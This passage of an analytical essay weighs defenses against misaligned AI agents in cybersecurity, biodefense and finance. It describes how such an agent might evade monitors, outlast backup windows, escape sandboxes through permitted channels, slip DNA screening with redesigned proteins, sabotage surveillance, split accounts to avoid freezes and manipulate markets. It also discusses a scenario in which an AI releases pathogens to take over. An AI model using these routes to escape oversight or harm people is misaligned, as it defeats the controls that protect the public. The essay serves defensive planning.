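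The time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation varies widely. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year. For 23 percent of them, that evidence dates from the day of publication or earlier, so prompt patching would not have helped. For 61 percent, it came more than a month after publication, and for 30 percent, more than a year after. An organization that installed every patch within a month would have closed most of these flaws before anyone was known to have exploited them.

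The share exploited by the day of publication had been 29 percent in 2025, so there was no sign in early 2026 that AI was shortening the time defenders have. But half a year is a short period, and VulnCheck can count only the attacks that someone noticed. The delay could shrink most for flaws that attackers now take months to use. If attackers waited because nobody had bothered to write an exploit, cheap agents could use those flaws within days.

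Many organizations take more than a month to fix serious flaws. SafeBreach (2026), a security company, quotes averages of 55 days for flaws in devices and networks and 74 days for those in applications. These figures come from a vendor's report for 2024 and may not represent organizations in general, but they fit the common complaint that installing patches takes longer than writing them. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

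Withholding the strongest models can give defenders a head start. In August Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5 available for scanning customers' code. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes that users receive the model's findings rather than direct access to it. But Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models, including open-weight ones, trail the best by a few months at most. After almost seven months of Glasswing, maintainers had patched one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them. At that pace, attackers would have models as good as Mythos Preview long before maintainers had patched the rest.

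Funders are starting to pay for repairs. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from AI and software companies to help maintainers handle reports, and Anthropic has since committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. Each user of the software still has to install the patch, and neither program pays for that last step.

### Hospitals, schools and power grids

That last step is hardest for organizations that can't simply restart their computers. A hospital may have a scanner whose manufacturer has to approve each update, and a power company may be able to shut down control equipment only during planned maintenance. A small school district may have no one whose job is to install patches.

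These organizations could face more attacks as others improve, even if the total number of flaws in the world falls. A capable attacker can learn from each patch where the old version is weak, so more patches reveal more ways into systems that haven't been updated. Substitution makes the problem worse, because an agent that finds a bank well protected can attack a less protected hospital instead.

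Even human attackers can do great harm. *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (The Record, 2025) quotes an American health official who said a ransomware attack on the hospital operator Ascension likely cost up to $1.6 billion. In such an attack, criminals make computers unusable and demand money to restore them.

Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing and similar programs insufficient on their own. They want public investment in AI-assisted security tests for these organizations, and rewards for people who find flaws in their systems. The tests would help a hospital find its weaknesses, but if it still can't install the patches, it has to rely on measures that limit the damage from unpatched flaws.

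### Limiting what an intruder can do

Restricting access under the rule of least privilege is the cheapest of these measures. If a hospital's appointment system can't open patient records, neither can an intruder who takes it over. The intruder has to find another way in, and each extra step takes time and may expose him. The rule therefore relies on attackers being impatient or afraid of discovery. An AI agent can test thousands of accounts for forgotten permissions and combine several that look harmless.

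An agent restricted by least privilege can also look for a flaw in the software that enforces the restriction. Anthropic's published findings include several such flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems that would let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. Least privilege still forces the agent to find a flaw like these, but an agent that finds one can get around the restriction.

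Isolation puts a stronger barrier around a program. A sandbox restricts what the program can reach on its computer, a virtual machine gives it its own simulated computer, and a separate network keeps groups of machines off the internet. Very few human attackers can break out of a well-built sandbox, and those who can usually save the method for valuable targets. AI can make this skill much less rare. Anthropic's list also includes a serious flaw in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, and a lesser one in runc, which starts many of the world's software containers. In October, The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reported critical flaws in another widely used sandbox.

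An agent doesn't have to break an isolation barrier if there is a permitted way through it. An isolated system still has to receive updates and send out results, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a service the company had provided on purpose. Some data moves in and out of even a network with no internet connection. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, spread partly on USB drives.

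Isolation can still be very strong where little data has to pass through it. A pump controller that only sends out readings can sit behind a device that physically lets data flow only outward. Even a highly skilled attacker can't use software to send a command back through the device, although someone could still carry one in on a USB drive. An office computer can't be protected this way because it has to receive email, web pages and shared files.

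Monitoring is used to detect intruders who have got past the other defenses. It works best against those who are in a hurry or don't know what normal activity looks like, because they set off alarms. A careful agent could use stolen passwords during working hours, copy small amounts of data, and study the alarms before acting. It could also attack the monitoring software, which has to read whatever the attacker sends. Anthropic found serious flaws in the virus scanner ClamAV and in Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks.

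Speed is already a problem for human guards. SafeBreach quotes a Mandiant estimate that criminals who sell access to hacked networks pass it on to ransomware gangs in a median of 22 seconds. Automated monitoring can respond that fast, and AI can help it recognize less obvious attacks. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

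If everything else fails, an organization can restore its systems from backups, though this can't undo the theft of data. Restoring usually works against ransomware gangs, who want to be paid soon and can't wait long in every network they enter. An agent that wanted lasting control could wait until every backup contained its changes. If a company keeps backups for 90 days, the agent would have to stay hidden for 91. Organizations can reduce this risk by keeping copies that can't be altered, including some much older ones, and by practicing rebuilding machines from clean software.

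Anthropic recommends strict default settings, two-factor authentication and complete logs because they improve security without depending on any one patch arriving in time. This makes them especially useful to a hospital with old equipment. They also limit the harm from undiscovered flaws, which can't be patched. Against a strategically adaptive agent, they mainly force it to take more steps, each of which gives the defender another chance to notice and remove it.

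### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification tries to rule out flaws rather than find them. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do. It might require that one user can never read another user's files. The engineers then construct a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification, and a computer checks each step.

Unlike the other defenses, a proof doesn't depend on the attacker being unskilled, impatient or alone. If the proof is right and its assumptions hold, no input can break the rule, so making more attempts doesn't help the attacker. In the model above, verification reduces the number of flaws of a certain kind to zero, which ordinary testing can almost never do.

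Verification has remained rare because it takes so much work. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code, while Wireshark has 4.9 million lines. Buterin expects AI agents to make verification widely available. Unlike bug finding, this would favor the defender, because an attacker with the same agents can't use them to get past a correct proof.

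An attacker could look for something the proof doesn't cover. The most common type of flaw in Anthropic's list of published flaws lets an attacker write data outside the memory a program has set aside for it. A proof of memory safety would eliminate such flaws. It would not have caught a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let anyone become an administrator, since a program can handle its memory correctly and still give access to the wrong person.

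Engineers can add a rule about administrators only if they think of it. Researchers had proved that the handshake that sets up a secure Wi-Fi connection keeps its encryption key secret. In 2017 the Belgian researcher Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker could still decrypt traffic by tricking a device into reinstalling the same key. The key stayed secret, as researchers had proved, but their proof did not cover what happens when a device reuses it. Buterin has this kind of error in mind when he says that human intentions are hard to specify. A strategically adaptive agent would look for such gaps between what the engineers proved and what they wanted.

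Hardware is another gap, because the seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked as described. In 2018 researchers revealed the Spectre attacks, which extract secrets from correct programs using traces that processors leave when they run predicted instructions in advance. Buterin wants manufacturers to design critical chips so that others can verify them, and names the IRIS project as a possible starting point. But chips take years to design and replace, so hardware will probably improve much more slowly than software.

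Finally, the people who run a verified system can still give an attacker access. If an agent persuades an administrator to create an account for it, the software will correctly follow the administrator's instructions.

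## Biodefense: screening, detection and physical barriers

A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but people stay vulnerable to a new virus until somebody develops and distributes a vaccine or treatment. A contagious virus also keeps spreading without help from whoever released it, so catching the attacker doesn't stop the outbreak. Biodefense therefore tries to keep attackers from getting dangerous pathogens, and to detect and slow any outbreak that happens anyway.

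These measures differ greatly in how much the defender must know about the threat. A company that screens synthetic DNA orders needs a list of dangerous sequences. A laboratory that monitors sewage for new viruses needs no such list, but it has to recognize that something unusual is spreading. An air filter works without any information about the pathogen. This difference is important against a strategically adaptive agent, because an attacker who knows what a defense is designed to detect can choose something else.

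### Controls that recognize known dangers

Most laboratories that need a gene send its sequence to a company that makes the DNA. Before filling an order, careful companies use software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes a growing consensus that companies should also verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a sequence of concern, check that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it. Controls on materials work in a similar way. In the United States, for example, only registered laboratories may hold the pathogens and toxins on an official list.

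These controls rest on the assumption that an attacker wants something on a list. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested that assumption in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025). They used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, changing the sequences while trying to preserve what the proteins do, and ran about 76,000 of the designs through the screening software that DNA companies use. The software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

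Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how the team worked confidentially for ten months on a software update before publishing its findings. DNA companies around the world received the update, but the updated tools still missed about 3 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

The 3 percent is an average over designs that one team made with the tools of the time, so the worst case could be higher. It also doesn't measure an attacker's chance of obtaining a working toxin, because the team worked entirely on computers and nobody knows how many of the designs would be harmful. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who led the project, expects new weaknesses to keep appearing and wants researchers to keep looking for them. If he is right, DNA screening will depend on a cycle of finding and patching, as software security does, though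 far fewer organizations have to install each patch than with most software.

Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, are more pessimistic. They argue that AI models trained on proteins can propose entirely new ones, and that nobody can tell from the sequence alone whether a new protein is dangerous. This is too sweeping for altered versions of known proteins, most of which the updated software caught. The objection is fair for truly new proteins, and a comment collected by the Science Media Centre also calls predicting them a significant future challenge. But the same uncertainty hinders the attacker, because if only laboratory tests can show what a new protein does, an AI that designs one has to get somebody to test it.

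Screening has almost no record against real attackers. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. That is reassuring about human attackers, but it is little evidence of how screening would perform against an AI agent looking for its gaps.

### Who has to screen

For years, American companies screened orders voluntarily. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* recounts how the government made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, with the first rules due to take effect in April 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement 15 months late, on November 5, 2026.

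Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. These may run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

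The largest change is that suppliers will no longer vouch for themselves. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening and verify that screeners meet them. NIST will also test the system by acting as an attacker, which simulates an adaptive opponent much better than a fixed checklist does. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

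The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover buyers who receive no federal funding. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. In June 2026, scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

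Screening rules vary outside the United States. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that an international standard has existed since 2024 but no country has to adopt it. The United Kingdom published guidance the same year, and *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes it as similar to the American approach. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) suggest in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

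Partial coverage is a serious weakness against an attacker who can choose his supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Since some suppliers would still fail, Monrad and colleagues also want enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which ones. This secrecy protects well only if probing suppliers is risky. The duty to report flagged orders adds to the risk, because a failed attempt may lead investigators to the buyer.

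### What a trial with novices measured

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires not only DNA but also other materials, specialized equipment and tacit know-how, meaning skills learned by doing. They would strengthen the controls on these other requirements, for example by tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to search for gaps.

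*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on know-how. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 76 of them access to the internet alone, and 77 access to both the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters.

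Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). Among AI users, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

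So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models built for biology make fewer errors, and the researchers also expect novices' ability to get help from AI to change.

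The trial is better evidence about human misuse than about autonomous AI agents. It measured whether advice from models helps untrained people who have a goal and can do the physical work themselves. Many participants struggled to get good answers from the models or to notice bad ones, but an agent acting on its own knowledge would not have this problem. Its difficulty would be getting the physical work done, and it would have little reason to rely on novices if it could find skilled people.

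However, the trial left out some of the steps that would be hardest for a program on a server. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. The low success rate in both groups still suggests that written instructions are a poor substitute for practice. An agent directing untrained helpers through text would probably have faced the same obstacle, at least with 2025 models.

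### Surveillance that looks for anything unusual

If a pathogen gets past these controls, detecting it early offers the next chance to stop it. A standard PCR test copies a genetic sequence chosen in advance, so it can't find a virus that nobody expected. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as city sewage or aircraft wastewater. Software then searches for relatives of known viruses, or for any sequence that becomes more common from week to week, as a pathogen's would in an epidemic.

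Searching for growth depends very little on predicting what the attacker will do. An attacker can change a virus's sequence, but a virus that infects more and more people will usually leave more and more copies of itself. Nor does the search depend on anyone feeling ill, unlike the usual system in which doctors report strange cases.

Wastewater monitoring may not give a clear signal until many people are infected. Viruses that infect people make up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so laboratories must sequence a great deal of it to find them. Most wastewater programs still test mainly for a list of known pathogens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) judges the American system structurally unable to detect and respond to some classes of threat. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential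 AI threats* says fears about AI led the administration to revive biosecurity work years after deep cuts.

Detecting an attack helps only if someone can respond to it. Feldman and Feldman want the United States to be able to design a treatment within days of an attack and manufacture it within weeks. They concede that this is harder than designing the threat. A treatment has to hit its target, be safe for patients and be possible to make in large amounts, and much of the data on what works in patients is private or scattered. In 2025 the federal government had no standing capacity to produce such treatments quickly.

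*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats attribution, or working out who caused an outbreak, as a way to deter attacks. Like an audit, attribution relies on the attacker fearing punishment, so it might deter an AI agent's human helpers more than the agent itself.

### Barriers that work on any airborne pathogen

Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filters remove particles from it, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate germs that float through their light. Some lamps shine only above people's heads. Newer ones use a wavelength called far-UVC, which barely penetrates skin and eyes, so they can light a whole room while people are in it. Respirators are filters that people wear. An N95 respirator must stop at least 95 percent of test particles, but air leaks in around its edges, and American workplace rules assume only a tenfold reduction in what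 the wearer inhales.

These barriers work without identifying the pathogen. A filter catches a particle because of its size and motion, regardless of which genes are inside. Ultraviolet light damages DNA and RNA, and every virus and bacterium needs one or the other to reproduce, though some withstand the light better than others. Redesigning a protein to evade screening software doesn't help a virus get through a filter. A defender could also announce where all the filters are without making them any worse at cleaning the air.

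An attacker can still switch to a disease that clean air doesn't stop, such as one that spreads through food, water or insects. Clean air also doesn't protect people in buildings without the equipment. Defenders don't need to predict which airborne pathogen an attacker will choose, but they do have to cover most of the places where people infect each other.

Around 1940, the engineer William Wells put ultraviolet lamps in some classrooms of schools near Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic, susceptible children in these classrooms were far less likely to catch the disease than those in classrooms without lamps. Later trials in other schools found weaker effects or none, probably in part because the children also infected each other on buses and outside school.

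### Does an 18-fold cut stop measles?

Vitalik Buterin relies on such measures in his reply to AI 2027, a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Buterin estimates that better air quality could reduce transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, would reduce it another threefold, and a simple boost to the airways' immune defenses another 1.5-fold. He puts the combined reduction at "perhaps 10-20x" and concludes that no existing airborne disease, even measles, could then keep spreading.

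The three factors multiply to 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A disease keeps spreading as long as each case infects more than one other person on average. In a population without immunity, the usual estimate is that each measles case infects 12 to 18 people. An 18-fold cut lowers this to between 0.7 and 1.0, so Buterin's conclusion barely holds. It fails with a tenfold cut, the lower end of his range, because each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people.

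Both results assume that the measures reach all transmission. If they reach only a share c of it, a disease that would otherwise cause R infections per case causes

R × (1 − c + c / 18).

Suppose R is 6 and the measures reach 80 percent of transmission, cutting that part by a factor of 18. Each case then causes about 1.5 new infections (6 × (0.2 + 0.8 / 18)), and the disease spreads. Stronger measures in the same places would not stop it, because the uncovered 20 percent alone causes 1.2 infections per case.

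| Infections per case without measures | Tenfold cut everywhere | 18-fold cut everywhere | 18-fold cut on 80% of transmission | Share an 18-fold cut must reach to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 71% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 88% |
| 12 (low estimate for measles) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 97% |
| 18 (high estimate for measles) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 100% |

Real coverage could protect less well than this formula suggests, because the formula treats the unprotected 20 percent as spread evenly through the population. If a whole town lacks protection and its residents mostly infect each other, the disease spreads there almost as fast as before.

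The factors are illustrations, and Buterin cites no trials to support them. The fourfold reduction from better air is plausible for a single room. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate, removing it from the air four times as fast eventually leaves a quarter as much. But people who talk face to face inhale each other's breath before it mixes with the air in the room, so room equipment protects them less.

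Cutting the dose to a quarter also doesn't always cut the risk to a quarter. In the Wells-Riley model, a standard model of airborne infection, the probability of infection is 1 − e^(−D), where D is the dose a person inhales. At a dose of 0.1, a fourfold cut lowers the probability almost fourfold, from 9.5 to 2.5 percent. At a dose of 4, the same cut lowers it only from 98 to 63 percent. Cleaning the air therefore reduces risk by the smallest proportion where exposure is heaviest, such as in a small room shared for hours with someone who has a very contagious disease.

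Quarantine reduces transmission threefold only if the tests detect the infection and people act on the results. If the tests miss a new pathogen, the other two measures together cut transmission sixfold, which would still leave a pathogen as contagious as measles at 2 to 3 infections per case. The measures' effects can also overlap. An office's air filters prevent fewer infections if infected people are already staying home.

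Even when the measures fail to stop a disease, they can slow it greatly. If each case infects 6 other people, a single case leads to about 60 million new infections in the tenth round, provided enough people are still susceptible, compared with fewer than 60 if each case infects about 1.5. The slower epidemic would still infect more than half the population if nothing else changed, so the defender has to use the extra time to produce vaccines or expand protection.

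Equipment now in place prevents far less than 80 percent of transmission. Most ventilation systems are designed for comfort, and few homes have germicidal lamps or enough filters. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for how much clean air a building needs to limit infections, but it is voluntary unless a government adopts it. Buterin replies to AI 2027 that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install lamps and filters. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't help if an attack comes before AI can build that quickly.

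### Several pathogens, silent spread and sabotage

In AI 2027, the superintelligence releases a dozen pathogens at once. This would severely strain defenses that need a separate response to each pathogen. Twelve diseases could require twelve tests and twelve vaccines, all produced by the same laboratories and factories. Filters and lamps don't have this problem, because a filter that removes one virus from the air removes the others too. Sequencing can also pick up several pathogens in one sample, although people still have to work out what each one does.

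The pathogens in the scenario also cause no symptoms until almost everyone is infected, so doctors would have nothing to report before then. Buterin answers that widespread sequencing would still find the new genetic material, even in attacks that combine several pathogens. He is probably right that it would be hard to infect most of the world without leaving a trace, but someone has to be sequencing samples in enough places to find it. The scenario also assumes that an AI could make pathogens spread this silently, which nobody has shown.

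Physical barriers reduce the harm from a late alarm. Suppose each round of infection takes five days and the authorities respond two weeks late. Daily new infections grow about 150-fold during the delay if each case infects 6 others, but only about threefold if barriers cut that to 1.5. Surveillance is therefore much more useful in a population that already has clean air.

An AI could also attack the defenses themselves. Screening and sequencing run on computers, and an intruder might make a monitoring system report that nothing is wrong. Buterin accepts that his argument fails unless three conditions hold: local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, the AI can't hack everyone's defenses at once, and it doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. The second condition makes biodefense depend on cyber defenses, which hospitals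 and small agencies often lack.

The simplest barriers are the hardest for an AI agent to sabotage remotely. Respirators and portable air filters with ordinary switches have no software. A central ventilation system controlled over the internet is more convenient in normal times, but it gives an attacker a way to turn it off. There is a good case for protecting against AI agents with equipment that works without a network, even if it costs more to run.

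Proponents of downstream defenses also point out how much physical work an attack requires. An AI can copy itself in seconds, but cells grow at their own pace and shipments take days. Each purchase, delivery or helper could reveal the plan. Defenders therefore have more chances to stop the attacker than they would in an attack on a computer network. The protection is weaker if the work resembles ordinary research, or if the helpers don't know what they are helping with.

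Buterin calls a full biological war with an AI extremely dangerous, but he expects the measures to make a complete AI victory unlikely, which he thinks could deter the AI from attacking. He leaves out mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and mosquito-sized drones, though he thinks neither could produce the sudden victory that AI 2027 describes.

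## Financial safeguards: thresholds, trading halts and stress tests

An AI agent that needs laboratory supplies, rented computers or human helpers usually has to pay for them. Banks could therefore hinder a misaligned AI by denying it accounts and money. Financial rules could also limit the damage from an AI that trades, by keeping markets and banks working when it makes a large mistake or deliberately causes turmoil. Regulators wrote nearly all of these rules for people and companies, many of whom have always looked for ways around them.

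### Keeping money and helpers from an agent

Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account. This works against human criminals because a convincing false identity takes effort to create and a real one gives the police someone to trace. An AI agent could recruit a person to open an account, but its user may already have given it access to one. *Agents of change*, a 2026 speech by Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden, describes work on agents that could pay for a holiday or refill a refrigerator on request. A customer who uses such an agent passes the identity check honestly, but the bank learns nothing about the agent's goals. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. Banks will also need to establish which system started a payment, for whom, and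 with what authority.

Transaction monitoring, in which software looks for unusual payments, relies on criminal payments looking different from legitimate ones. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000 and found that the hijackers' transactions had looked ordinary. Banks' controls at the time were designed to catch drug money and large frauds. An AI agent that earned money by writing software for clients would be just as hard to spot, because monitoring can detect a suspicious source or pattern but rarely an intention.

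Reporting thresholds are easier to avoid because they are public. Dennis Hastert, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives, made 15 cash withdrawals of $50,000 each from 2010 to 2012 to pay hush money. American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and in 2012 employees of his bank asked him about the withdrawals. He then withdrew another $952,000 in at least 106 transactions, all below $10,000 and averaging about $9,000.

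Hastert was caught anyway, because splitting up withdrawals to avoid a report is itself a crime and the pattern looked suspicious. He pleaded guilty in 2015 and was sentenced to 15 months in prison. The threshold worked only because there was also a law against avoiding it and people looked at the whole account.

An agent could make its total holdings harder to detect by spreading its money over many accounts. Suppose it uses 20, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being noticed by its bank. If banks freeze only the accounts they notice, the agent loses 10 percent of its money on average. If noticing one account lets them find and freeze all 20, the agent keeps its money only when every account escapes notice, which has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The average loss rises to 88 percent, even though banks are no more likely to notice any given account on its own.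 But linking accounts is difficult when they belong to different people at banks in different countries.

Companies require a manager's approval for large payments. An agent that handles invoices could keep each invoice below the approval limit or deceive the manager. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of his colleagues. Human criminals planned the fraud, but it undermined the assumption behind many approvals that people can recognize their colleagues. Calling the colleague back on a known number would be a stronger check.

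All these controls also make it harder for an agent to hire people, since most workers want money they can spend. They don't stop an agent from persuading people to help for free. In the British government's tests, for example, an agent tried to talk a software maintainer into approving malicious code.

### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

A pattern in people's behavior may disappear when a government relies on it. The Lucas critique, published by the American economist Robert Lucas in 1976, holds that past data cannot show what a new policy will do if the policy changes how people decide. For example, higher inflation had often gone together with lower unemployment. But if a government raised inflation to create jobs, workers and companies would come to expect it and adjust wages and prices, and the jobs would not last.

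Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made a related point in 1975 about attempts to control the economy through the money supply. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law.

Suppose a bank has 100 criminal customers, 80 of whom make large cash withdrawals, and 10,000 honest customers, 100 of whom do. Criminals then account for 80 of the 180 customers making large withdrawals, or 44 percent. Once the bank sets a threshold for reporting large withdrawals, all but five of the criminals keep theirs small, while the honest customers have no reason to change. Now only 5 of 105 reports concern a criminal, about 5 percent, and the bank misses the other 95 criminals. The original data were correct, but they described criminals who had no reason to avoid large withdrawals.

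Keeping a rule secret slows an agent's search for ways around it. The agent could still learn the rule by seeing which payments go through, though it might lose an account with each attempt. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2019) lists optimization against the system among the ways AI could destabilize finance. Human traders and their lawyers already do this, but an AI could compare far more combinations of trades and rules, so the first way around a new rule would probably appear sooner.

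### Rules that keep markets stable

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, stop again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. Such halts are based on the assumption that fear or error is driving prices down and that people will use the pause to think and find buyers. An agent that wanted to cause losses could stop selling once the index had fallen 6.9 percent. It could also rush to sell just before a halt to avoid being stuck with its shares.

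Human investors may have done the latter in China in January 2016. The country had introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall and a full closure after 7 percent. Falling prices triggered both on the first day. On the fourth day, trading ended within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. They blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell as prices approach the threshold. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, so nobody can say exactly how much the rule contributed.

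Position limits cap how much of an asset one trader can hold, which makes it less profitable to manipulate the price. Suppose an agent has a bet that pays $5 million if a price crashes. It can raise the chance of a crash from 10 to 60 percent by selling at a loss of $2 million. This adds 0.5 × $5 million = $2.5 million to the bet's expected payoff, for an average profit of $0.5 million. If a position limit halves the bet, the sales add only $1.25 million, which is less than the $2 million they lose.

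The limit depends on regulators knowing who controls each account. If the agent can place the other half of the bet through a second account that seems unrelated, manipulation becomes profitable again. The limit also depends on the trader seeking a profit. An agent whose goal was the crash itself might spend the $2 million without making any bet.

Capital rules require a bank to fund part of its assets with its owners' money, so that the owners absorb losses before depositors do. These rules assume the official measure of risk matches the real risk. Under the international rules of 2004, a standard calculation required capital of 8 percent for an ordinary business loan but only 1.6 percent for many securities with top ratings. A bank with $8 billion in capital could therefore hold $100 billion in such loans or $500 billion in such securities. If the securities lost 2 percent of their value,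 the $10 billion loss would wipe out the bank's capital.

An AI that a bank had told to maximize the return on its capital would have reason to look for these assets, even without any wish to do harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks bought large amounts of top-rated mortgage securities that proved much riskier than their ratings suggested. Regulators later added a simpler rule that ignores ratings and requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total assets plus certain other commitments. The same $8 billion now supports at most about $267 billion in securities, and a 2 percent loss would cost $5.3 billion, which the bank could survive. The simple rule alone would encourage banks to choose riskier assets, because safe ones require just as much capital, so the two rules together leave fewer gaps than either does alone.

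The date of measurement can also matter. In 2008, a few months before it went bankrupt, the investment bank Lehman Brothers used temporary transactions to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of its second quarter. This lowered its reported ratio of net assets to capital from 13.9 to 12.1.

Regulators use stress tests to estimate how banks would fare in an imagined crisis. The tests rely on the assumption that a bank that survives the scenario would also survive a real crisis, but a trader who knows the scenario can choose assets that do well in it and badly in others. A mismatch between the scenario and a real crisis can also arise by accident. In February 2023 the Federal Reserve published a test whose main scenario had short-term interest rates falling. Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet subject to the test, failed a month later after rising rates had reduced the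 value of its bonds. An adaptive agent could search for such mismatches deliberately. Varying the scenarios makes this harder, as does letting participants respond to each other over several rounds, which the Bank of England has tried with financial firms.

### Simulations of trading without competition

Laws against market manipulation and price fixing mostly target agreements and intent, so they may not cover algorithms that harm a market without either. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several traders have private information about what an asset is worth. Each trader's orders reveal some of this information by moving the price, which reduces everyone's profit. The traders would earn most if they all traded cautiously, but each has an incentive to trade more aggressively than the others.

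Learning algorithms that controlled the traders settled on cautious trading and earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating or being programmed to cooperate. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, explains that prices in such markets reflect less information and that the markets become less liquid, meaning it is harder to trade without moving the price.

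The first of the two mechanisms Dou and colleagues found is punishment. Suppose two traders each earn 10 a day when both are cautious and 6 when both are aggressive, while a trader who is aggressive alone earns 15. A trader who turns aggressive for a day gains 5. If the other trader notices the unusual price and responds with two days of aggressive trading, the first trader earns 4 less a day, losing 8 in total. An algorithm can learn from experience that aggression loses more than it gains. According to the survey, this mechanism arises only when prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too large.

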